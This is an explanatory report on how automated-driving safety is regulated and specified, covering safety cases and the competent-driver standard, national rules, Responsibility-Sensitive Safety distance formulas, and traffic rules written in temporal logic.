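The forum is preparing a guidance document to help manufacturers and authorities interpret the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for adoption, about two months after Regulation 185 is expected to enter into force. The first manufacturers to apply may therefore have to work from a draft of the guidance.

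GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage that treats "competent and careful" as a general concept, not a particular model of a driver. Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking account of differences between countries. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, start from the behaviour expected of a good driver, or combine the two. The passage does not presume that any one approach is better.

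A reference driver can be a simple model with a reaction time and a braking rate. (UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, contains numerical models of this kind.) If the driver travels at speed $v$, reacts after time $t_r$ and brakes at rate $a$, the distance needed to stop is

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s. A reference driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 27.7 metres to stop, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An ADS that hit the pedestrian at 20 km/h would have done better than this driver.

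A careful driver might have slowed to 40 km/h on seeing the van. With the same reactions and brakes, that driver needs only 19.9 metres and stops in time, so the ADS fails when compared with this driver. The first model tests competence in an emergency but ignores whether careful driving might have prevented it. Under a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer could instead list slowing down near parked vans as something a careful driver does, and show that the ADS does it.

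Manufacturers can also compare crash rates, but the result depends on which drivers they include. Suppose, with invented figures, that drunk, drowsy and distracted people do 5% of American driving and account for 40% of deaths. Everyone else does 95% of the driving and accounts for 60% of deaths. If the overall rate is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for this second group is 1.10 × 0.60/0.95, or about 0.69. A vehicle with a rate of 0.9 would be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the average sober, alert and attentive driver. The proposed guidance calls for "appropriate selection, processing and interpretation" of such data but does not specify which drivers to include.

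### How a safety case is built

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is a test result, an analysis or a record that supports a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a group of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger one. For the two cars in one lane, part of a case might look like this:

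- Claim: on city streets at up to 50 km/h, the ADS poses no unreasonable risk of running into the vehicle ahead.
  - Argument: the ADS can run into the vehicle ahead only if it follows too closely, notices the vehicle too late or loses braking, so it is enough to control these causes.
    - Claim A: the ADS always keeps a gap in which it can stop. Evidence: a mathematical proof, plus recordings from track tests.
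    - Claim B: the ADS detects the vehicle ahead early enough. Evidence: detection distances from road tests by day, at night and in rain.
    - Claim C: the ADS can stop safely after any single brake fault. Evidence: tests in which engineers disable parts of the braking system.

A reviewer can challenge this argument at several points. Claim A may rest on a proof that assumes dry asphalt, and the evidence for claim B may include only a few hours of driving in rain. The argument is also incomplete. Another car can cut in so closely that the ADS has no time to restore the gap, even with accurate sensors and perfect brakes, so the top claim could be false even if every listed test succeeds. A real safety case has far more branches, and most of the work goes into finding such omissions.

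Even a complete claims-arguments-evidence tree does not set the standard for its top claim. Somebody still has to decide how often the car may run into the one ahead before the risk becomes unreasonable. The manufacturer could use a limit from a quantitative risk norm or a comparison with a careful driver.

Who the reviewer is depends on the treaty. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists the reviewer as a type-approval authority for Regulation 185 and a designated assessor for the global regulation. The draft also calls for an independent review of the case, but the Alliance says the draft does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, or who is responsible if a reviewer approves a case and the vehicle later proves unsafe.

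The Alliance's more basic criticism is that the draft mixes an argument that the vehicle is safe with an argument that it complies with each regulation. A vehicle can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe if the drafters failed to foresee a dangerous situation, just as a system can pass verification against its specification and still fail validation.

ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 can supply much of the material, but carmakers that already follow the ISO standards worry about doing the work twice. The Alliance wants regulators to accept compliance with those standards wherever they overlap with the UN rules on safety management.

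### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, as published in 2022, gives an indicative rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. The rate reflects accident data for comparable kinds of transport, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. A vehicle with a higher estimated rate would not automatically fail, and one with a lower rate would still have to meet the regulation's other requirements. The recitals explain that automated driving systems are too complex to assess through performance requirements and tests alone, so manufacturers must also supply documentation showing that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks.

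The draft EU driving requirements also left room for interpretation. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes a requirement that the ADS be able to "leave sufficient space with the vehicle in front to avoid a collision". This is the gap constraint $g(t) \ge d_{\min}$ without a value for $d_{\min}$. The draft also allowed the ADS to lose this space temporarily when another vehicle cut in or slowed down, but required it to readjust afterward. An engineer would have to decide how much space is sufficient and how quickly to restore it.

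In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. The first aim closely resembles the UN standard, and the second resembles positive risk balance. The government called for evidence on the statement in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

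A vehicle can meet one of the British aims and fail the other. If the careful drivers in the invented American example set the benchmark, the vehicle with 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles would fall short of it, but could still make the roads safer by replacing average drivers. A fleet that drove as well as careful people could make the roads more dangerous if it mainly attracted passengers from buses and trains, because there would be more cars on the road. Because the Act includes both aims, it is more demanding than either the UN comparison or a simple reduction in deaths.

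### The United States and China

American law makes a standard such as "competent and careful" hard to adopt. Federal vehicle safety standards must be objective and practicable, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, without needing an authority's approval before sale. A manufacturer can certify that a car stops within a stated distance, but it is much less clear how it could do so for careful driving. The Alliance raises the same objection to the duty to obey traffic rules, because states and cities write those rules and many require judgement.

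In January 2025, when NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme for overseeing automated vehicles, it wrote that the data, methods and metrics needed for performance standards "do not yet exist". The agency is now updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and behavioural competencies. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, so final guidance is probably some way off, and binding performance standards will probably take longer still. Congress could change the framework. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not, and members have since introduced other bills under that name.

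The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could require safety cases through an ordinary regulation on documents and procedures, which would not have to meet the test for a performance standard. The agency would then audit companies' cases without approving vehicles in advance.

In June 2026 China's industry ministry said it had finished drafting a mandatory national standard, which was going through approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The ministry says the standard covers the core technical content of the global regulation and adds more detailed requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, with a clear minimum level of safety for each. It also covers user training to discourage misuse. Like the UN rules, it combines several kinds of testing, but it adds a uniform set of test scenarios.

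### Flexible outcomes or measurable thresholds?

Supporters of flexible requirements can point to NHTSA's admission. If nobody yet knows which measurements predict safety, a fixed threshold may be based on the wrong one. A company could also tune its software to a published list of test scenarios without making it any better at others. A single threshold would also suit few vehicles. A slow shuttle on a campus and a lorry on a motorway need to demonstrate different abilities, which a safety case can accommodate.

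Owens (2025) argues in a policy brief that slow type-approval regimes have held back development in many countries, while the more flexible American framework makes early testing easier. Owens also argues that faster deployment would save more lives. These arguments support freedom to test more clearly than they support safety cases, because a regulator that had to read thousands of pages before approving a vehicle could be slower than one that ran a fixed test.

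The main arguments for thresholds are predictability and consistency. The Alliance notes that the draft requires manufacturers to address "reasonably foreseeable" situations without specifying how many scenarios are enough, and warns of an "infinite test space". Consistency is particularly important under the 1958 agreement. If one country's authority accepts a reference driver who never slows for parked vans and another's doesn't, a manufacturer has a reason to apply to the more lenient authority and sell in both countries.

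Consumer advocates also want measurable criteria. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, told NHTSA that any comparison with a competent and careful driver needs "clear, objective and measurable safety criteria", as Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight* reports. It also wants companies to disclose how many miles they drive with the ADS engaged, because crash counts mean little without mileage. Consumer Reports and the carmakers disagree over who should check safety. Consumer Reports warns against relying solely on manufacturers' assertions and calls for independent verification or regulator-led evaluation. The Alliance wants to keep self-certification and doubts that any jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft.

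The Alliance would have regulators rely on the absence of unreasonable risk until researchers can measure a careful driver. Like "competent and careful", that standard has no measurable threshold, and it gives an engineer even less to work with because it doesn't specify a driver to compare the vehicle with. It may, however, be easier for a manufacturer to defend in court.

Better measurements could narrow the disagreement. The European Commission recently presented tests of two simple indicators on recorded driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicators were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision if neither vehicle changed speed. Distance scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash will be rated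 more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

Both indicators are informative, but neither could serve as a pass mark alone. Because crashes are so rare, any limit on following distance strict enough to catch most of them would also flag many harmless moments. The indicators are more useful for monitoring a fleet after approval, when the manufacturer could treat a steady fall in following distances as a warning before anyone is hurt.

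Regulators can use both a safety case and fixed tests. A common set of scenarios, like the one China plans, can exclude vehicles that fail at basic tasks, and the safety case can cover situations that no list includes. The scenarios would still need pass marks, which for car-following means putting a number on "sufficient space".

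## How can safe driving be written as worst-case constraints?

Engineers can calculate a sufficient following distance from worst-case assumptions about how late the rear car could react, how weakly it could brake and how suddenly the car in front could stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model whose driving rules are built on calculations of this kind. All three researchers worked for Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

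RSS attempts to express the legal duty of care mathematically. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for an automated car that never causes an accident and compensates, within reason, for other people's mistakes. Reasonable care doesn't require preventing every crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it. RSS is designed for the worst that other road users might reasonably do, which is milder than the worst they physically could do.

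In plain words, the model has five rules. A car must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way. It must take care where it can't see, and it must avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

### The safe following distance

The two cars are again in one lane, with the rear car at speed $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking anyone could reasonably expect, and travels $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops.

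The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it starts to brake. At the worst moment it was speeding up, at a rate of at most $a$, so during the response time it covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, which takes at most another $(v_r + a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$. The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

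$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}$$

Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the model takes $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. Once the two cars are at the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with $a$ = 3 m/s², $b_{\min}$ = 4 m/s², $b_{\max}$ = 8 m/s² and a response time of 0.5 s. The safe distance is then 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

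| Response time | Rear car brakes at | Front car brakes at | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per hour in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1.9 s | 1,670 |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42.9 m | 2.9 s | 1,140 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 16.5 m | 1.1 s | 2,570 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 2.0 s | 1,540 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | No limit | 41.9 m | 2.8 s | 1,160 |

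The physics is the same in every row, but the longest distance is 2.6 times the shortest, so much of the safety judgement lies in the choice of parameters. An engineer who enters 6 m/s² instead of 4 for the rear car's braking shortens the required distance by 11 metres, but assumes that its tyres, brakes and software will always achieve 6. In the last row the front car could stop instantly, so the rear car must keep the distance it would need to stop before a wall. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow on that assumption. They want regulators to set the values, which determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

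One clear advantage of a formula over a rule of thumb is that it scales correctly with speed. The two-second rule gives 30 metres at 15 m/s, slightly more than the distance in the first row of the table. At 30 m/s it gives 60 metres, whereas the RSS formula with the same parameters gives 83, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

### The proper response, and the other rules

A car closer than the safe distance has not necessarily done anything wrong, since another car may have just pulled in ahead of it. RSS classes the situation as "dangerous" and requires a "proper response". During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. After that, it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. This rule determines how quickly a vehicle must restore the safe distance, which the draft EU requirements did not specify.

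*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes each RSS rule as a condition and a response, where a car that begins the response while the condition holds will not crash. A supervising program can use this rule to leave the main driving software in charge while the condition holds and hand control to a simple braking program when the condition fails.

Cars also need space at their sides. No car holds a perfectly straight line, so RSS ignores sideways wobble smaller than a set width $\mu$. In the worst case, both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. The initial gap must be large enough that they still end up at least $\mu$ apart. With invented values (a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of 0.8 m/s² and $\mu$ = 0.1 metres), two cars running parallel need 0.16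 metres between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 0.5 m/s, they need 0.63 metres.

Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines who has to act. Suppose a driver in the next lane, travelling at the same speed as the ADS, starts to move over 10 metres ahead of it. The cars are already too close lengthwise, so the danger begins when the sideways distance also becomes unsafe. This is the precise definition of a reckless cut-in, and the driver changing lanes must stop moving across. If the same driver moves over 40 metres ahead and brakes later, the lengthwise distance becomes unsafe last and the ADS has to brake.

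When the other driver doesn't respond properly, the ADS must still brake or move aside to prevent the crash if it can do so without violating its duties to anyone else.

At junctions, a car on the minor road is at a safe distance as long as it can stop before entering. The car with priority may then drive on normally. Even with a green light, though, it must avoid hitting a car stuck in the junction if it has room to brake. RSS treats pedestrians similarly, with different parameters. With a response delay of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², someone standing in a residential street could move half a metre before stopping, so a car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around them. RSS does not hold the car responsible if a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when the car is already too close to stop.

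Worst-case constraints are harder to write for areas the car cannot see. If a car had to allow for a vehicle travelling at any speed behind every building, it could never join a main road. Under RSS, it allows only for hidden road users moving at reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would let a car passing a parked vehicle assume that no pedestrian will dart out from behind it, so a careful driver who slows down near parked vans may be doing more than RSS requires.

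A car may also assume that the vehicle it is following keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. Without this assumption, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres back in case the leader swerved and revealed a stationary vehicle, and many motorway drivers follow much more closely. If the leader does swerve at the last moment, the follower may hit the stationary vehicle even though it obeyed every rule. The leader is at fault but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such an accident has no clear culprit.

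### What the no-collision theorem assumes

The central claim of RSS is that no collisions can occur if all road users comply with it. The proof considers one pair of cars at a time. A collision can only happen in a dangerous situation, which begins when the gap is exactly the safe distance. That distance is defined to leave enough room for the proper response, which ends with the cars at a safe distance again or at a standstill. The same reasoning applies each time danger begins during the trip.

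In heavy traffic, each nearby vehicle limits how fast a car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. These limits cannot contradict each other because RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape a vehicle approaching from behind. If it did, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry would have to speed up and brake at the same time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the longitudinal part of this argument with a computer-checked proof.

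The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Everyone responds within the response time and can always brake at $b_{\min}$.
- Nobody brakes harder than $b_{\max}$.
- Every car knows where the visible road users are and how fast they are moving.
- Everybody follows the rules, including the human drivers.

The last of these will not hold on any public road for decades, so the theorem is mainly a check that the rules are consistent. A weaker result is more useful in practice. A car that responds properly will not run into the car ahead, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. In a single lane where nobody can cut in, this holds however badly everyone else drives.

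Even that result requires $b_{\min}$ to be smaller than $b_{\max}$. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car is following a lorry, both at 15 m/s, when the lorry starts braking at 4 m/s². The car reacts in one second without accelerating, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of 0.9 metres, but the car closes 2 metres on the lorry while reacting and another 2 before their speeds match, so it needs 4 metres. The formula misses the collision because it compares only stopping distances, and the vehicles would collide before they stopped. Koopman and colleagues extend the formula to cover such cases.

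### Whose assumptions?

IEEE (2022) turned part of this approach into a standard, IEEE 2846. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must take into account, whether they use RSS or another model. The standard does not set values for these assumptions, but a companion document, IEEE 3321, gives developers methods for choosing and checking them. An amendment to IEEE 2846 has also been approved. IEEE states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data According to Assumptions* (2023) shows one way to set these values, deriving limits on speed and acceleration from recorded traffic in four scenarios. The rate at which real road users exceed these limits can be measured.

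If each manufacturer chooses its own values, their cars may not be safe together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a chain of cars, equally spaced and travelling at the same speed. A regulator publishes a reference car, and each manufacturer tests its own car both in front of and behind the reference car. The invented figures below are for cars travelling at 15 m/s, 15 metres apart.

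| Car | Reaction time | Braking | Distance to stop when following | Distance to stop when braking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 30.0 m | 22.5 m |
| A | 0.9 s | 5 m/s² | 36.0 m | 22.5 m |
| B | 0.9 s | 7 m/s² | 29.6 m | 16.1 m |

Car A can follow the reference car, because it needs 36 metres and has 15 + 22.5 = 37.5. The reference car can follow B, because it needs 30 metres and has 31.1. Both A and B pass in every combination with the reference car and with copies of themselves. But when A follows B, it needs 36 metres and has only 31.1, so it crashes.

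Li and colleagues derive a stricter test. A new car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking reference car, and it must stop within the longest distance that any reference car needs, unless it could safely follow the hardest-braking car on the road. Car B fails the braking requirement, and car A fails the stopping-distance requirement. If the regulator adds a second reference car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², B passes and A still fails. Publishing more reference cars commits everyone to a more definite convention, much as a country commits to driving on the left.

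A shared value of $b_{\max}$ in RSS is a convention of the same kind. However, Koopman and colleagues point out that a strict cap on braking would lengthen stopping distances and cause more crashes of other kinds. For example, a car limited to braking at 5 m/s² to protect whoever is behind it will hit some pedestrians it could have missed.

NVIDIA published the Safety Force Field model in a 2019 white paper. It gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop in lane, and calculates which stretch of road each would sweep through and when. If two of these regions overlap, the cars must act to remove the overlap, at least as strongly as their procedures require. The model treats lengthwise and sideways movement together, whereas RSS has separate formulas for each. It still needs a response time and a braking rate for everyone involved and, like RSS, leaves open who chooses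 these values.

UN Regulation 157, on lane keeping, is less demanding about what other drivers might do. Its tests include a family of cut-in manoeuvres that the system must survive. When a slower car enters the lane and keeps its speed, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is more than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s², and the second for a short delay. If an ADS is doing 60 km/h and the other car 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 seconds, or a gap of about 9 metres. The RSS safe distance for the same two cars, with the parameters in the first row of the earlier table, is about 46 metres. The difference arises because RSS allows for the slower car to brake hard as soon as it has moved over, and credits the ADS with weaker brakes. The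 two figures also have different uses. Nine metres marks the hardest cut-in that the ADS must be able to survive, and 46 is the gap it should restore afterwards.

The regulation's guidance also contains a simulated driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and who can brake at up to 0.774 g (about 7.6 m/s²). The ADS should prevent any collision that this driver could have prevented. A later version added a second model that begins to brake gently while a conflict is still developing, which is closer to what people mean by a careful driver. Both models are used to test whether a competent person would have avoided the crash, whereas RSS tests whether the car broke a rule.

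### Blame is not harm

Mobileye's claims for RSS are about responsibility for accidents. According to Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model*, a car that follows the model "will never cause an accident", and the company believes such cars would be responsible for accidents a thousand times less often than human-driven ones. They could still be involved in many accidents that other drivers cause. If an RSS car brakes at 7 m/s² for a plastic bag, it stays within the assumed limit of 8 m/s², so a tailgater who hits it is to blame. The robotaxi fleet that Koopman and Widen describe, which other drivers keep rear-ending, could comply fully with RSS.

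Defenders of RSS can reply that no car can prevent every crash, and that RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre when one is available. This is a good answer for dangers that other people create, but a weaker one when an ADS provokes the danger by driving in a legal yet surprising way. A limit on the rate of all collisions would account for crashes provoked this way better than any rule about fault.

RSS can also assign fault incorrectly. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes a vehicle that helps other road users by departing from its proper response. RSS would count that vehicle as the one that misbehaved. The paper proposes instead measuring how much each road user's movement reduces the options open to the others.

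The law may also require more than blamelessness. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, describe a 2021 amendment to German traffic law that requires automated vehicles to have an accident-prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage. They argue that applying the amendment means determining whether a collision was avoidable. An ADS that cannot stop in time for a pedestrian crossing against a red light is blameless under RSS, but it should still brake, because hitting someone at 20 km/h does much less harm than at 50 km/h.

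### Errors in perception and changes in the road

The RSS formula assumes that measured speeds and distances are correct, and IEEE 2846 explicitly excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope. A developer can easily allow for small errors by adding a margin. For example, if the front car is doing 13 m/s but the ADS measures 15, the safe distance in the first row of the table should be 3.5 metres longer. A margin doesn't help if the sensors never detect a motorcyclist, because the ADS doesn't calculate a distance to someone it hasn't detected.

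Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that sensing needs its own guarantee. They aim for at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, which would take on the order of a billion hours of driving to demonstrate. They propose having at least two independent subsystems detect every object. If each missed something critical once in about 32,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough for validation. But the failures may not be independent, since heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

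Friction is a problem even for a car with perfect perception. Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked for Mobileye's owner Intel, list reasons why a car might brake less well than expected, including worn or overheated brakes, puddles, slopes and bends (a tyre that is turning the car has less grip left to slow it). On a 10% downhill slope, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off each car's braking, which raises the safe distance in the first row from 28 to about 37 metres. The hardest case is a road surface that changes partway through a stop. If the front car brakes on dry asphalt at 8 m/s² and the rear car does all its braking on ice at 2 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of 62 metres. The front car's maximum braking is also uncertain, because some cars can brake at more than 1 g.

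Nobody would want to use a car that always kept the distance needed in the worst conditions. Koopman and colleagues instead divide the ODD into many "micro-ODDs", each with strict limits on conditions such as friction and slope, so that engineers can prove a safe distance for each one. On an icy hill, the car switches to the distance proved safe for icy hills. The remaining probability of error is the chance that the car has chosen the wrong micro-ODD. Koopman and colleagues reject the easier option of calling a value "worst case" when it holds only most of the time, because it "simply buries the problem". Many choices of $b_{\max}$ are open to that criticism, since setting it to 8 m/s² relies on harder braking being rare.

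### Caution and the flow of traffic

Cautious parameters use up road space. In the first table, raising the response time from half a second to one second cuts lane capacity by almost a third. Other drivers are also more likely to move into long gaps, and each time one does, the ADS has to drop back again. Technology that shortens the response time therefore helps traffic. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the model to vehicles that hand some of their driving functions to outside computing services. If a network delay added a tenth of a second to the response time, the safe distance would grow from 27.8 to 30.8 metres.

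*ScenePilot* (2026) relaxes RSS to generate difficult test scenarios. It treats RSS distances as deliberately conservative, which is desirable in a deployed car, but a good driver could still escape many situations that RSS classes as dangerous. The method therefore uses shorter distances, derived from the physical limits of braking and steering, to find survivable situations that the software under test handles badly.

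*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how nearby traffic will move, infers RSS parameters such as braking limits from vehicles' recorded movements, so the parameters vary with the road and the weather. This makes them more realistic and less conservative, which suits forecasting, but setting safety limits this way would be risky. On a road where most people tailgate and rarely brake hard, the inferred $b_{\max}$ would be low, and the resulting safe distance would be too short if the car ahead made an emergency stop.

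## How can traffic rules be written in formal logic?

The RSS formula gave a safe following distance of 27.8 metres for two cars at 15 m/s, but a traffic rule also has to specify when the ADS must keep that distance, which exceptions apply and how quickly the car must restore the distance after an exception. Temporal logics can express all of this. Computer scientists first used them to specify programs, and researchers have since translated parts of German and international traffic law into them.

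### One rule in each logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from statements that are either true or false at each moment, such as "the light is red". A first attempt at a red-light rule might be

$$\square\big(\text{red} \rightarrow (\text{behind line}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{green})\big)$$

Read aloud, this is "always ($\square$), if the light is red, then ($\rightarrow$) the car is behind the line until ($\mathcal{U}$) the light is green". The formula has a fault. A car that enters the junction on green breaks the rule if the light turns red before the car is across, because it is no longer behind the line. The remedy is to narrow the condition:

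$$\square\big((\text{red} \land \text{behind line}) \rightarrow (\text{behind line}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{green})\big)$$

The rule now applies only if the light is red and ($\land$) the car is still behind the line. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) handles exceptions the same way. It splits each rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts the exceptions in the premise.

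LTL can put events in order, but it cannot express how long something lasts, as *TR2MTL* (2024), a framework for translating traffic rules automatically, points out. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time intervals. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, use it for the German stop-sign rule. Without the conditions that identify the sign and exclude traffic lights, their formula is

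$$\square\big(\text{crossing line} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\square_{[0,3]}(\text{at line} \land \text{stationary})\big)$$

or "always, if the car is crossing the stop line, then at some earlier time ($\mathbf{O}$, for 'once') there began a period of three seconds ($\square_{[0,3]}$) throughout which the car was at the line and stationary". "At the line" means less than a metre from it, and "stationary" means no faster than 0.1 m/s. The researchers chose these values, including the three seconds. The formula also relies on their assumption that each scenario contains only one intersection. On a longer trip, a stop at the previous stop sign would satisfy it.

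Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to measured quantities. The gap constraint for the two cars is already an STL formula. With the minimum set at 27.8 metres, it becomes

$$\square_{[0,\infty)}\; g(t) \ge 27.8$$

or "at all times from now on, the gap is at least 27.8 metres". Keeping the minimum fixed, whatever the cars' speeds, simplifies the arithmetic.

All three logics describe a single course of events. None of them can express the requirement that a car must always be able to reach the hard shoulder, because that depends on what could happen as well as what does. Sogokon and colleagues explain that computation tree logic can express such requirements by referring to the different ways events might continue. Probabilistic temporal logics add limits on how likely an event may be.

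### Measuring how close a car came to breaking a rule

A true-or-false verdict treats a narrow escape and a comfortable margin alike. STL also has a robustness score, $\rho$, which measures how far a run is from the boundary between obeying the rule and breaking it. For a comparison such as $g(t) \ge 27.8$, the score at time $t$ is the margin, $g(t) - 27.8$. The logical symbols then combine the margins:

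- "Always" takes the smallest score in the period, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

A run with a positive score obeys the rule, and a run with a negative score breaks it. If an ADS records gaps of 35, 30 and 26 metres, its score is

$$\rho = \min(35 - 27.8,\; 30 - 27.8,\; 26 - 27.8) = \min(7.2,\; 2.2,\; -1.8) = -1.8\ \text{m}$$

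The car was 1.8 metres too close at the worst moment. If the smallest gap had been 30 metres, the score would have been 2.2, and the car would still have obeyed the rule even if its sensors had overestimated every gap by two metres. In their survey of methods, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider such a margin useful for laws that require a "sufficient" distance.

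Because the score depends only on the worst moment, a car that is 1.8 metres too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stays there for an hour. The units also matter when a formula combines different quantities. If the smallest gap is 30 metres and the car is doing 54 km/h where the limit is 60, the margins are 2.2 metres and 6 km/h, so the gap appears closer to a breach. In metres per second, the speed margin is 1.7, so the speed appears closer. Changing units cannot turn a pass into a failure, but it would affect planning software that tried to maximise the combined score.

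### Allowing for a cut-in

The simple rule is unfair to an ADS that loses its gap because another car moves into it. A better version allows three seconds to recover:

$$\square\big(g(t) \ge 27.8 \;\lor\; \mathbf{O}_{[0,3]}\,\text{cut-in begins}\big)$$

This means "at all times, either the gap is at least 27.8 metres or ($\lor$) another car began to cut in at some time in the last three seconds". It follows the safe-distance rule for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues.

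Suppose the 26-metre gap appears two seconds into the recording, just as another car starts to cut in. The table shows how the recording continues, with one measurement per second, for an ADS that recovers quickly and one that recovers slowly.

| Time | 0 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 6 s | Simple rule | With exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 35 m | 30 m | 26 m | 27 m | 28 m | 29 m | 30 m | −1.8 m | +2.2 m |
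| Slow recovery | 35 m | 30 m | 26 m | 26.3 m | 26.6 m | 26.9 m | 27.2 m | −1.8 m | −0.6 m |

The exception covers the measurements from 2 to 5 seconds. An engineer can leave them out of the score by giving the statement "another car began to cut in" a score of plus infinity when it is true and minus infinity when it is false. The quick car's smallest remaining margin is then 2.2 metres, so it passes. The slow car is still 0.6 metres short when the rule applies again at 6 seconds.

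For three seconds, this exception permits any gap, even if the ADS accelerates towards the car in front. RSS requires the ADS to brake in this situation, and a complete specification would need a second formula to express this requirement.

### Overtaking on German roads

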